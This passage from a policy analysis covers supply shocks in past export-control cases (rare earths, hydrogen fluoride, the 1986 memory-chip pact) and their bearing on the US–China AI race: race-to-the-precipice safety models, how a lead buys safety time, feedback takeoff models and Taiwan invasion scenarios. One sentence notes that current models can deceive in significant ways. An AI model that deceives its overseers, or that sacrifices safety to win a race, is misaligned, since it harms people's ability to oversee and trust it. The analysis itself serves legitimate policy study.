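where tr_es is how much of element e industry s needs, including the amount in its suppliers' products, and comp_e is a score from 0 to 100 for how hard the element is to replace. They then compared more and less exposed industries before and after 2010. Outside China, an industry one standard deviation more exposed had 7.4% more patents for saving or replacing rare earths after the shock. Its exports also grew 0.35 percentage points a year faster. Chinese industries showed no clear effect of either kind.

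One of the patents came from the South Korean company Daesung Electric, which designed a position sensor without rare-earth magnets and gave the recent price rise as its reason. The export result is an average, and for the United States alone the estimate is too imprecise to distinguish from zero. In Alfaro and colleagues' economic model, innovation removes almost all of the loss other countries would otherwise suffer. They set the strength of that innovation to match the patent data, so the model doesn't independently confirm the effect.

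New supply grew much more slowly. Australia's Lynas began refining light rare earths in Malaysia in 2013. The American company Molycorp reopened California's Mountain Pass mine but soon went bankrupt, and the mine restarted only in 2018 under MP Materials. Japan therefore needed well over a decade to cut its dependence on China to 60%.

About fifteen years after the dispute, China still did about 90% of the world's rare-earth refining. It has the cheapest known source of the heavy rare earths, a type of clay that nobody has developed elsewhere. Refining is also slow and toxic, and most ores contain radioactive thorium, so plants cost more in countries with strict environmental rules. The end of the quotas probably mattered as much, because it lowered prices and hurt new refineries that had planned on high ones. Foreign manufacturers also managed to use smaller amounts of rare earths, which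 helped them but reduced demand and made it harder for China's competitors to survive. The surge in patents ended after 2015.

### Japanese chemicals for Korean chips

In July 2019, Japan began to require a separate licence for each sale of three materials to South Korea: hydrogen fluoride, which chipmakers use to etch and clean wafers; photoresist, which they use to print circuits on wafers; and fluorinated polyimide, which goes into flexible displays. Japan cited lax Korean controls on resale, but the media widely saw the move as retaliation for Korean court rulings on wartime forced labour.

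*The Impact of Export Controls on International Trade* (Makioka and Zhang, 2024) reports that Japan's hydrogen fluoride exports to South Korea fell by about 97%, relative to comparable trade, in the first quarter of the controls. Exports of the other two controlled materials barely changed. The photoresist controls covered only the type used in extreme ultraviolet machines, which was less than 1% of the trade category by weight, and Japan soon eased the licensing.

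Samsung and SK Hynix never had to halt production as some had feared, according to Asia Economy's *A Wake-Up Call for Accelerated Localization*. Korean chip exports did fall in late 2019, but world demand for memory was also weak, so Makioka and Zhang don't treat the fall as clear evidence of damage.

Korean buyers found hydrogen fluoride in the United States and Taiwan. Makioka and Zhang note that Japan's exports to the United States rose at the same time, so some of the American supply may have been Japanese. Samsung reportedly bought advanced photoresist from a Belgian joint venture of the Japanese company JSR. A Japanese company could therefore keep a Korean customer by supplying it from a third country.

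The Korean government promised 7.8 trillion won (about $6 billion) over seven years to produce strategic materials at home. Korean companies mostly built more capacity. *Firm Responses to Export Controls* (Baek, Hayakawa and Park, 2026) found no increase in research spending among those that could make the controlled materials. By September 2020, Samsung had begun using Korean hydrogen fluoride.

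Japanese hydrogen fluoride makers lost about 6 billion yen (roughly 64 billion won) a year in Korean sales, according to a Nikkei report that Kwon summarised. South Korea spent an average of more than 1.1 trillion won a year on its programme, which covered about 100 products. The lost trade alone could not have justified such spending, so South Korea was paying mainly for security.

Morita Chemical, one of the main Japanese producers, resumed exports of high-purity hydrogen fluoride in January 2020, according to Asia Economy's *Japan Grants Additional Permission for Hydrogen Fluoride Exports*. Most of the business didn't come back. Korean imports of hydrogen fluoride from Japan were 86% lower in 2020 than in 2018. They rose 34% in 2021, but Asia Economy's *3 Years of Japan's Export Restrictions* implies that they were still only about a fifth of their 2018 level. Some Japanese companies limited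 their losses by expanding production in South Korea, but their factories in Japan still lost the sales.

China may have gained the most. Its share of South Korea's hydrogen fluoride imports rose from 52% in 2018 to 78% in the first seven months of 2022, according to Li (2022). South Korea had reduced its dependence on Japan partly by depending more on China. Japan's share of South Korea's photoresist imports fell more slowly, from 93% in 2018 to 65% in 2024, according to SemiMedia (2025).

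### The 1986 memory-chip agreement

The 1986 agreement between the United States and Japan restricted supply by raising prices. American chipmakers had accused Japanese rivals of selling memory chips below cost. Prices had collapsed during a slump in 1985, and nearly every American producer had stopped making DRAM, the main type of computer memory. To avoid American import duties, Japan accepted minimum prices for its companies' chip exports to the United States and agreed to monitor prices elsewhere.

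Japan's trade ministry could raise export prices only by getting companies to sell less. The companies were slow to comply, and traders smuggled cheap chips into the United States from Canada and Mexico. A car boot held about 25,000 chips, so a $2 price difference made one trip worth about $50,000. In April 1987, the United States put 100% tariffs on $300 million of Japanese goods, and the companies cut output. *Trade Politics and the Semiconductor Industry* (Irwin, 1996) reports that the price of a common DRAM chip rose from about $2.20 at the end of 1986 to $3.50 two years later. A boom in computer sales caused much of the increase.

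Japanese producers made about $1.2 billion in profit on a single generation of DRAM in 1988, while American computer makers paid more for memory. Baldwin (1994), in *The impact of the 1986 US-Japan semiconductor agreement*, adds that the agreement's price floor did not apply inside Japan, which gave Japanese computer makers an advantage over foreign rivals. Of the American memory makers, only Texas Instruments and Micron benefited much, and none that had left the market returned.

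The higher prices also helped Samsung, Hyundai and Goldstar enter the market. Memory makers' costs in that period fell by about 20% each time their total past output doubled, according to research cited in *How the United States Marched the Semiconductor Industry into Its Trade War* (Bown, 2020). Suppose a new company's first chips cost $3 each to make. It loses money at a price of $2.20 but makes a profit at $3.50. After its total output has doubled twice, each chip costs $1.92 to make, so a few years of high prices can create a competitor that survives even if the price returns to $2.20.

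South Korea's share of American chip imports rose from roughly 8% in 1988 to 15% in 1989, though a change in customs categories makes the comparison imprecise. By the early 2000s, four companies supplied 80% of the world's DRAM. Two of them were Korean, and none were Japanese. The agreement can't explain all of that shift, because Samsung had decided to enter the market in 1983, with technology licensed from Micron, and the price floors ended in 1991.

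### Substitutes, duration and allies

| Case | Substitutes | Length of the restriction | Cooperation by other suppliers | Supplier's position afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US satellites | European satellites | 15 years | None; European agencies funded a rival product | Lost share, then regained it |
| Chinese rare earths | Few other refiners, but manufacturers could use less | About five years | Hardly needed, given China's near-monopoly | Kept about 90% of refining |
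| Japanese hydrogen fluoride | Producers in China, Taiwan, the US and South Korea | Most severe for about six months | None | Lost most Korean sales |
| Japanese memory chips | Korean chips, after a few years | Five years | None from South Korea, which the deal left out | High profits, then strong Korean rivals |

The availability of substitutes explains these outcomes better than the length of the restriction does. Japan lost hydrogen fluoride customers within months, while American satellite makers recovered under rules that lasted 15 years. Allied cooperation matters mainly because it can keep substitutes off the market.

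Like the three older cases, these four are a biased sample, because striking failures attract the most attention. Satellite companies, which wanted looser rules, also had a reason to publicise their losses. A less famous result of the 2019 dispute is that Japan's photoresist sales to South Korea hardly suffered, though they had been worth over five times as much as its hydrogen fluoride sales there.

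The satellite case is the most relevant warning for American chip controls. No foreign company can yet do with advanced AI chips what Alcatel did with satellites, because the factories that could make them depend on American tools, and Japan and the Netherlands restrict exports of some of their own. Even the ITAR-free satellites turned out to contain American parts, and removing American technology from a chip factory would be much harder. The danger would grow if Dutch or Japanese toolmakers began designing machines without American parts to sell to China.

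The satellite rules also applied to friendly countries, which gave European governments a reason to fund an alternative. Most chip controls focus on China and a few other countries, but the June 2026 order on Anthropic's models covered everyone. Broad restrictions like that are more likely to create rivals among allies, even while American chip companies earn record revenue.

The memory agreement suggests that a few years of scarcity and high prices could help Chinese chipmakers enter the market for good. But Samsung could license the technology it needed from an American company, whereas the controls on tools and know-how hold back Huawei and CXMT.

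China's mineral controls could have different results for different minerals. Gallium resembles hydrogen fluoride because other countries know how to produce it and mainly need to build capacity. Yttrium and the other heavy rare earths resemble the 2010 case, so manufacturers will probably learn to use less long before new refineries can replace Chinese supply. If China eases the licences, that might discourage competitors less than the end of the quotas did in 2015, because buyers now have reason to expect another cut.

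## How a changed lead alters race pressure

A longer American lead could make the AI race safer by giving American developers more time for safety work before China caught up. It could also make the race more dangerous, because China might respond to falling behind by taking more risks with its own AI or trying to hold the United States back. Both claims concern race pressure, the incentive to move faster or accept more risk because a rival is close. Either can be right, depending on how long the lead is and how much each side fears the other's victory.

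### Effort in a close race

Economists first studied this problem in patent races between companies. Suppose a patent is worth $100 million, and an extra $10 million of research raises a company's chance of winning by 20 percentage points when the race is close. The extra research is worth $20 million to the company, so it spends the money. If its rival is far ahead, the same research might raise its chance by only two points, which is worth $2 million. The company then gives up, and its rival can slow down too.

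Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues showed in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (1983) that even a small lead can make a follower give up if the follower has no way to leap ahead. *Racing with Uncertainty* (Harris and Vickers, 1987) models a race in which luck affects each side's progress. In that model, the leader works harder than the follower, and both work hardest when the gap is small.

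By this reasoning, both sides ease off when an embargo widens the lead and work harder when a shock hits the leader. The comparison with AI is loose, though, because a patent race has only one winner, while an AI developer in second place can still earn money from its models. A longer American lead is therefore unlikely to make China drop out.

### Safety in a close race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, added safety to the race. Each team in their model has a capability c, which chance assigns, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (full precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is

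c − s

and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A success is worth 1 to the team that achieves it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards the rival. At e = 0 it doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

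Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader's is higher by a gap of Δ. To overtake a leader with safety s, the follower must cut its own safety below s − Δ, so s − Δ is the most it can expect from winning. If it lets the leader win, it expects s(1 − e). Overtaking isn't worthwhile as long as s − Δ is no more than s(1 − e), which simplifies to

s ≤ Δ/e

The leader therefore chooses s = Δ/e, the highest level of safety that doesn't tempt the follower, or full safety if the gap Δ is larger than the enmity e. With enmity at 1, the chance of disaster is 50% at a gap of 0.5 and rises to 70% if a shock cuts the gap to 0.3. These numbers only illustrate the direction of the effect, but they support the claim that a longer lead makes the race safer.

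In this version the follower never gambles, because the leader sees the threat and cuts its own safety first. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe's *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022) studies when a laggard would gamble by cutting safety to get ahead. The model above suggests that if the leader takes full precautions and doesn't react, perhaps because it underestimates the follower, the follower will gamble whenever Δ is smaller than e, since it has to accept a chance of disaster of about Δ to win.

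With enmity at 0.5, a follower accepts a 10% chance of disaster when it is 0.1 behind and a 40% chance when it is 0.4 behind, but gives up when it is 0.6 behind. A wider lead can therefore make the race more dangerous up to a point and much safer beyond it. If that is right, a half-enforced embargo could be worse for safety than no embargo or a very tight one.

### Spending the lead on safety

A leader that is 10 months ahead can stop advancing for up to 10 months to work on safety and still finish first. If a shock cuts the lead to six months, the leader has four fewer months for that work. A year-long halt in Taiwanese chipmaking would shorten the American lead by about four months.

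When the leader loses chips, it falls four months behind schedule, but the follower still reaches the leader's old level on the same date. Safety researchers have as much time as before, but they spend four months less of it with the most advanced system. When the follower loses chips instead, it reaches that level later, and the leader gains time with the most advanced system.

Researchers can probably learn more from time with an advanced system than from time with a weaker one. Amodei writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that slowing down made little sense in 2023, because models then couldn't act as agents or deceive anyone in a significant way. Current models can, so researchers can now study these problems directly.

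Some kinds of safety work use up more of the lead than others. Astral Codex Ten looked at American bills that would make the largest developers publish safety policies, test their models for dangerous abilities and report what they find. It estimates that such rules add about 1% to the cost of training a model, and that a stricter next round might add another 1%. The table converts this and other measures into months, assuming that effective compute grows tenfold a year.

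| Safety measure | Lead it uses up |
|---|---|
| Rules that add 1 to 2% to training costs | Two or three days |
| Rules that add 10% | Half a month |
| Moving half of all compute to safety research | 3.6 months |
| Slowing progress by a year | 12 months |

The United States could take the first two measures and stay ahead under every estimate of its lead, but it could not take the last one alone without falling behind. Amodei believes that an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, but that is longer than the American lead. Even the 13 months that strict chip controls might give the United States in 2027 would barely cover one year.

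According to Rhodium Group, Anthropic and many supporters of tighter controls conclude from this that the United States can pace its own development only if China slows down too. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) combines the two ways of slowing China down, calling for talks with China on AI safety while "holding the line on export controls".

A national lead is also hard for a single company to use for safety. OpenAI's compute advantage over Anthropic at the end of 2025 amounted to less than three months, so an American lab that stopped for 10 months would still be ahead of China but would have fallen behind another American lab. A shock to China's chip supply doesn't change the gap between American labs. American companies could use the longer lead for safety only by slowing down together, and Amodei notes that some forms of coordination face legal obstacles and need government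 support.

### When neither side knows the lead

Estimates of China's lag run from four to nine months. Suppose American leaders consider every value in that range equally likely. If they stop for seven months, they have a 60% chance of losing first place. To keep that chance at 10%, they can stop for only four and a half months.

A shock makes the size of the lead even less certain. Halving China's compute would probably add 1.5 to 4 months to the lead, making the estimated range 5.5 to 13 months. The midpoint would rise by almost three months, but a leader planning for the shortest lead in that range would gain only 1.5 months. The change would appear in benchmarks only months later.

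Uncertainty can also lead teams to take more precautions. Armstrong and colleagues found that teams take the most when no team knows its own capability or any other team's. The table applies their formulas to two teams, assuming that the largest possible difference in capability affects who wins as much as dropping all precautions does.

| What each team knows | Chance of disaster, enmity 1 | Chance of disaster, enmity 0.5 |
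|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 0% |
| Only its own | 67% | 56% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 42% |

A team that sees a close rival knows that cutting a corner would change the result, which a team with no information about capabilities can't tell. The United States and China already have some information, since they test each other's public models and know roughly how many chips each has. For them, better information about the lead could make the race either safer or more dangerous. When enmity is low, the race is safer if each side knows both sides' capabilities than if it knows only its own.

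With maximum enmity and no information, the chance of disaster also rises with the number of teams, from 50% with two to 80% with five. A supply cut that leads other countries to build their own frontier AI could therefore increase race pressure even if it lengthened the lead over China.

### Accidents and deliberate denial

A fire and an embargo can add the same number of months to a lead, but only the embargo gives the follower someone to blame. The table therefore assumes that an embargo raises enmity and a fire doesn't. Under the formula s = Δ/e, where Δ is the lead and e is enmity, the same lead then produces a lower s after an embargo than after a fire.

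| Situation | Gap | Enmity | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the shock | 0.3 | 0.5 | 40% |
| An accident widens the gap | 0.4 | 0.5 | 20% |
| An embargo widens the gap equally | 0.4 | 0.8 | 50% |

Deliberate denial makes this race safer only if it widens the gap by a larger proportion than it raises enmity. Suppose the gap is measured in months of lead, and the US chip ban accounts for two to six months of a 10-month lead. The ban then widened the gap by 25% to 150%, and it made the race more dangerous only if it raised enmity by a larger percentage. Nobody has measured enmity, so the model can't show whether the ban made the race safer.

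China's response to American chip restrictions is evidence of resentment. On November 16, 2026, the United States announced limits on renting chips to Chinese companies. China's commerce ministry replied the next day that the rule departed from what the two presidents had agreed, and threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). China's mineral controls have also mostly followed American restrictions, whereas the limits on helium exports during the Gulf war weren't aimed at a rival.

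Yet Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen three days after the announcement, and *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) described a warm meeting with hand-holding and a brief hug. Angry statements may be partly a bargaining tactic. No accident has cut China's chip supply on a similar scale, so there is no case to compare with the embargo.

Some supporters of chip sales argue that a modest American lead is safer because a large one would frighten China into working harder to catch up. Astral Codex Ten replies that anyone who wants a small lead for this reason can't also oppose safety rules because they would shrink it. This exposes an inconsistency, but it doesn't show that a large lead wouldn't make China work harder.

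### The lead as an argument about regulation

American officials and companies have mostly used the lead as a reason not to regulate. In 2025, Vice President Vance told a summit in Paris that too much regulation could kill the AI industry just as it was taking off. OpenAI warned the US government that the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030". *Mutually Assured Deregulation* cites both statements as examples of the belief that countries must give up safety rules to win.

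The argument became more prominent in September 2026, when Amodei called on the industry to slow down and Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman publicly agreed. The next day Trump said he wanted to keep the American lead "because whoever wins AI wins", as Superville and Tang (2026) reported in *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*. Two weeks later he said that people who wanted brakes on AI were trying to stop American progress "because we're leading China by a lot", according to *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026).

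OpenAI and Trump both cited the lead to argue against restrictions, though OpenAI treated it as fragile and Trump treated it as large. A longer lead may therefore ease the pressure on the leader less than the patent models predict. It gives developers more time for safety work, but politicians still have to allow or require them to use it.

Astral Codex Ten and *Mutually Assured Deregulation* both reject this use of the lead, for nearly opposite reasons. Astral Codex Ten argues that the lead is large and rests on chips, so cheap safety rules can't endanger it. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* argues that leads disappear too quickly to be worth the sacrifice, citing a drop in the performance gap between American and Chinese models from 9% to 2% in 13 months.

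But a percentage gap reveals little about how far behind a follower is in time, and a follower can stay seven months behind for years. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* also argues that good rules can speed up innovation, citing environmental standards that helped create the carmakers Tesla and BYD. Much of the research on this question concerns environmental rules, so it's a poor guide to whether safety tests would speed up AI development. The article's argument that AI capabilities spread quickly is stronger. If a developer skips precautions and a rival soon has the same dangerous capability, the extra speed has added little security.

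If a shock cut the American lead to a month or two, the argument in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* would get stronger, because there would be less of a lead to protect. Astral Codex Ten's argument would get weaker, which it concedes could happen once China solves its chip shortage, probably in the 2030s. At today's lead, Astral Codex Ten's argument is convincing for rules that would delay the United States by two or three days, but neither argument shows that the country could slow down for a year while China kept going.

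### Talks and the difficulty of keeping a settlement

A slowdown of that length would need China's agreement, and the US and Chinese governments have begun to talk about AI. During Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, they agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that in Shenzhen in November they agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they also agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

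None of this limits how fast either country develops AI. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported the two presidents' different positions on the day they met in Shenzhen. Their positions fit their places in the race, since the leader would lose more from a common limit. In September Trump had cited the American lead to explain why he refused to combine American and Chinese AI efforts, saying "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other."

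A shrinking lead would make a limit on AI development hard to keep, even if both sides signed one. Suppose the United States and China agree to stop training stronger models for a year while the United States is 10 months ahead, and both keep buying chips. A factory fire then cuts American chip supply, so the United States would end the pause only six months ahead. China could then demand better terms even if it had promised not to, because nothing forces it to keep that promise once its position has improved. American leaders who expect this have a reason to break the agreement while they are still 10 months ahead.

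When the lead is growing, the follower has the same reason to act early, so a widening lead could make a move against Taiwan more tempting to Beijing. In both cases, the side that expects its position to worsen has a preventive motive to act now. Short agreements reduce the problem because the balance can't shift far before the next negotiation. China's latest two-month extension of its mineral truce has that advantage, whatever Beijing's reasons for it. An agreement can also avoid the problem by covering things both sides want regardless of who is ahead. The incident channel is one of these, so it is more likely to survive a supply shock than a limit on training would be.

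## Shocks while AI speeds up its own research

With steady growth, a given cut in compute adds the same number of months whenever it happens. That stops being true once AI does much of the work of AI research, because each improvement then brings the next one sooner. A simple model of this feedback is

dA/dt = s·A^(1+p)

where A is a lab's capability, s is its basic research speed and p is the strength of the feedback. If p is zero, capability grows by a steady percentage. If p is 1, a lab that doubles its capability also doubles its growth rate. The speed s rises in proportion to C^λ, where C is compute and λ is how strongly research depends on it. Four times the compute makes research twice as fast if λ is 0.5, and four times as fast if λ is 1.

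When p is positive and s is constant, capability becomes infinite after a time

T = 1/(p·s·A^p)

Nothing real becomes infinite, so T stands for the time left until research meets limits that the model leaves out.

Suppose two labs have equal compute and follow the same path three months apart, with p at 1.

| Leader's time left | Follower's time left | Leader's capability as a multiple of the follower's |
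|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 15 months | 1.25 |
| 3 months | 6 months | 2 |
| 1 month | 4 months | 4 |
| 3 days | 3.1 months | 31 |

The lag is always three months, but the ratio grows without limit.

The gap in capability can grow while the lag shrinks, as it does in *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025. Its Chinese project is six months behind the American leader in mid-2026 and two months behind in August 2027. But in early 2026, AI makes the leader's algorithmic research 1.5 times as fast as it would be with human researchers alone, and by August 2027 it makes it 25 times as fast. At those speeds, the six-month lag equals nine months of research by humans alone, and the two-month lag equals 50 months.

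### Early and late shocks

Dividing a lab's compute by k multiplies its remaining time by k^λ. If λ is 0.5 and the lab loses half its compute, 12 remaining months become about 17, and 3 become just over 4. The table compares that lab with a rival that has the same capability before the shock and keeps all its compute, again with p = 1.

| | Shock with 12 months left | Shock with 3 months left |
|---|---|---|
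| Delay to the lab that loses compute | 5.0 months | 1.2 months |
| Rival's capability advantage two months after the shock | 1.06 times | 1.6 times |
| Rival's advantage when the rival has one month left | 4.2 times | 1.6 times |

A late shock sets a lab back fewer months but opens a capability gap much faster. An early shock eventually leaves the larger gap if the lab never recovers its compute, but it gives the lab more time to buy chips or copy its rival's methods.

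A shock to the leader can reverse the order if it comes early enough. The leader loses first place when its delay, T(k^λ − 1), is longer than the gap between the two labs' finishing dates. If that gap is three months and λ is 0.5, a leader that loses half its compute finishes second if it had more than about seven months left when the shock hit.

All this assumes that a lab loses chips it is already running. An embargo only stops new chips, so it acts too slowly to matter much late in a takeoff. If compute normally grows 3.3-fold a year, halving a lab's new supply with three months left would delay it by about three days. Losing half its installed compute then would delay it by five weeks. The power to switch off rented chips or damage data centres therefore matters more at that stage than the power to ban exports.

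### If research gets harder

If p is negative in the same equation, new advances become harder to find faster than better AI can compensate. At p = −1, capability rises by the same amount every month. A leader that started six months ago is then twice as capable as a follower that started three months ago. Two years later it is only 11% more capable, although the lag is still three months. If the labs have unequal compute, a capability gap remains. With λ at 0.5 and 7.2 times the compute, the leader ends up about 2.7 times as capable.

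Strong feedback could also be temporary. Kokotajlo and colleagues give an example in which AI makes research 100 times as fast, and the cost of training a model to a given level halves every few days. They expect only five to ten halvings before the research meets diminishing returns and physical limits, which would take 18 to 37 days. The leader's algorithms would then be 32 to about 1,000 times as efficient. A follower two months behind would face that whole disadvantage for several weeks, then reach the same limits. After that, the two would differ in effective compute only because they had different amounts of chips, so chip supply would matter again.

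Rhodium Group says the fundamental question in the American debate over controls is whether fully automated AI research gives the frontrunner a decisive lead or has gradual effects. The equation can't be used to answer this, because a temporary advantage decides the race only if the leader can make it permanent, for example by disabling the follower's data centres.

Current evidence shows that AI is speeding up part of the work. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reports that Anthropic's staff estimated a fourfold speed-up in coding in April 2026, compared with 1.25-fold seven months earlier. The researchers think the staff probably overestimate the speed-up, and Kokotajlo's own median is twofold. But coding is only one part of AI research, so even a large speed-up there doesn't show that p is positive.

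### How published scenarios treat the two countries

*AI 2027* models the United States and China separately. China has about 12% of the world's AI compute in mid-2026. By August 2027 it has 10%, while American companies together have 70%. Almost all of China's compute then goes to one project, which the scenario calls DeepCent. The leading American company, OpenBrain, has 20% of the world's compute. American companies together therefore have seven times as much compute as China, but OpenBrain has only twice as much as DeepCent.

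*Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), which supplies the scenario's figures, projects that world compute will grow from 10 million H100e in March 2025 to 100 million at the end of 2027. China's total share stays near 12 or 13%, but the part China uses to develop advanced AI rises from 2% of world compute to 12%.

The scenario raises the possibility of a Chinese attack on Taiwan but doesn't depict one. Chinese leaders consider a blockade or an invasion in 2026, and hawks urge action again in August 2027, when TSMC still makes more than 80% of American AI chips. The outlines of the scenario's two endings on the AI Futures Project website include no invasion, but Taiwan is sometimes invaded when the group runs the scenario as a tabletop exercise.

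An attack in August 2027 would have come too late to slow OpenBrain much. Dean projects that the leading company's compute will rise from 12 million H100e in the third quarter to 15 million in the fourth, so losing every new chip would have left it with about a fifth less compute. At λ = 0.5, that slows research by about a tenth. The scenario reaches superintelligence in December.

In later work for the project, Lifland and colleagues estimated in August 2026 that real progress was running at 70 to 90% of the scenario's pace. They still considered a 12% Chinese share reasonable, but saw no sign that Beijing had merged its AI projects. Their forecasting model follows the leading AI company and assumes progress is as fast as technically feasible, so it doesn't show how a supply shock would change the ranking of countries.

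The group's newer estimates, which Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* cites, put the United States' share of compute at 87% in 2026 and 84% by the end of the decade, while China's rises from 11% to nearly 16%. These shares appear to measure electrical power, which overstates China's share of computing capacity because its chips use more electricity for the same work. Europe 2031 puts China's current share at 11.5% by power but only about 5% in H100 equivalents.

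Who wins may also depend on when the takeoff comes and how long it lasts. AI Futures Project expects American compute to be decisive in 2027 or 2028 but thinks China would be in a strong position if the takeoff came in the 2030s. *A 2032 Takeoff Story* has AI match the best human programmers in 2032. In its fast branch, superintelligence follows within months and the United States wins. In its slow branch, superintelligence takes about 18 months by default, and China moves ahead by building more robots and using them to help make more chips. The author wrote the story in three days and now expects slower Chinese progress in lithography than it assumed.

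AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* is a recommendation rather than a forecast. In it, the American and Chinese governments act to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

A war could also begin for reasons unrelated to AI. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* criticises forecasters for leaving out this possibility, and cites a prediction market estimate of around a 37% chance that Taiwan would be invaded before 2030. It reaches no firm conclusion about which side would gain.

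### An invasion of Taiwan in the *AI 2027* figures

*Does the Taiwan invasion prevent mankind from obtaining the aligned ASI?* (ASI means artificial superintelligence), a forum post from mid-2025, takes the scenario's compute figures and adds an invasion of Taiwan, which the scenario leaves out. In May 2025, OpenBrain has about nine times DeepCent's compute. OpenBrain's compute then grows 3.4-fold a year, and DeepCent's grows fivefold. The invasion comes in March or November 2026 and cuts the American supply of new chips by a factor of 12 to 18. China merges its AI companies in May 2026, and the United States may merge its own after the invasion. Each merger multiplies the compute of the country's leading project by 2.5.

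The post then adds up C^λ for each project, month by month. This shortcut is reasonable because, in the feedback model, a lab's capability depends only on where it started and the running total of s.

| λ | Invasion | Other assumption | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | March or November 2026 | China steals no model | The US keeps its lead |
| 0.5 | March 2026 | China steals a leading American model | American leadership shrinks to three months |
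| 0.5 | November 2026 | China steals a leading American model | American leadership shrinks to eight months |
| 1 | March 2026 | American companies merge | The projects are level in June 2028 |
| 1 | November 2026 | American companies merge | The projects are level in October 2028 |
| 1 | November 2026 | American companies don't merge | The projects are level in February 2028 |

China's growth rate is the weakest assumption. In the post's scenario, both countries would have to rely on domestic chips, but the code reduces only OpenBrain's supply and lets DeepCent's keep growing fivefold a year. To sustain that growth, DeepCent would need about 40 million H100e by October 2028 if the chips run at 40% of their rated speed, as Dean assumes. China as a whole had about 2 million at the start of 2026 and would have about 4.5 million by October 2028 if Huawei kept adding 880,000 a year.

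Even in Epoch AI's optimistic scenario for 2030, Huawei's output only about doubles each year. If DeepCent's compute grows twofold instead of fivefold after a November invasion, OpenBrain finishes more than a year ahead, even if λ is 1.

Several of the post's other assumptions were wrong in ways that favour China. China had not invaded Taiwan by early December 2026, and Lifland and colleagues found no merger of its AI companies. The post's figures imply that OpenBrain had about 1.2 million H100e at the end of 2025, whereas Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had 1.7 million. The code also starts both projects at the same capability, although OpenBrain already had a lead. The assumed cut in American supply is more plausible, because American developers depend heavily on Taiwan.

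### What decides whether a shock settles the race

The result depends heavily on λ. The table shows the delay to a lab that loses half its compute.

| λ | Delay with 12 months left | Delay with 3 months left |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 2.3 months | 0.6 months |
| 0.5 | 5.0 months | 1.2 months |
| 1 | 12 months | 3 months |

China's current lag suggests that it would finish four to nine months after the United States. In that case, if the United States lost half its compute with a year left, China would finish first at λ = 1 but not at λ = 0.25. At λ = 0.5, either country could finish first. But China has less compute, so it would probably finish later than its current lag suggests, which makes a reversal less likely than these figures imply.

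Nobody has measured λ directly. AI Futures Project estimates that 1,000 times as many top researchers with the same compute would speed up progress only 25-fold. If doubling both researchers and compute doubles the speed, that implies a λ of about 0.53. According to Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, the group also asked human AI researchers how much faster they would work with many AI helpers but no extra compute, and most said only somewhat faster. But once AIs do most of the research, a cut in compute removes researchers as well as experiments, because the AIs run on chips. That would push λ towards 1.

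A shock to the follower does less damage if methods spread quickly. If every American method reached China within two months, an embargo could not put Chinese algorithms more than two months behind, though Chinese developers would still need chips to use them. But during a fast takeoff, two months could bring as much progress as years of ordinary research. Anthropic argues that acting now against both chip smuggling and distillation could secure an American lead of 12 to 24 months. Stopping only the smuggling would still let Chinese developers learn from American models through distillation.

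Stealing the leader's model weights, the trained parameters, gives the follower the leader's current capability but not its research speed. Suppose the follower has half the leader's compute and λ is 0.5. If the leader has 12 months of work left at the time of the theft, the follower finishes five months after the leader, but with three months left the gap is only five weeks. A theft can therefore let the follower make up the ground it lost to an earlier embargo, though the chip shortage keeps slowing its research.

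The leading lab's share of its country's compute determines how large a loss it can absorb. In *AI 2027*, the US government could seize other companies' data centres and raise OpenBrain's share of world compute from 20% to 50%. The United States could then lose 60% of its chips, and OpenBrain would still have as many as before. DeepCent already has nearly all of China's compute, so it has no such reserve, and a shock that halved both countries' compute could widen the American lead.

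A lab can also move chips from customers to research, but it has less room to do so as a takeoff proceeds. In Dean's forecast, the share of the leading company's compute that serves customers falls from 33% in 2024 to 13% at the end of 2027, while the share for research experiments rises from 4% to 35%. A supply cut late in the takeoff would therefore fall mostly on research.
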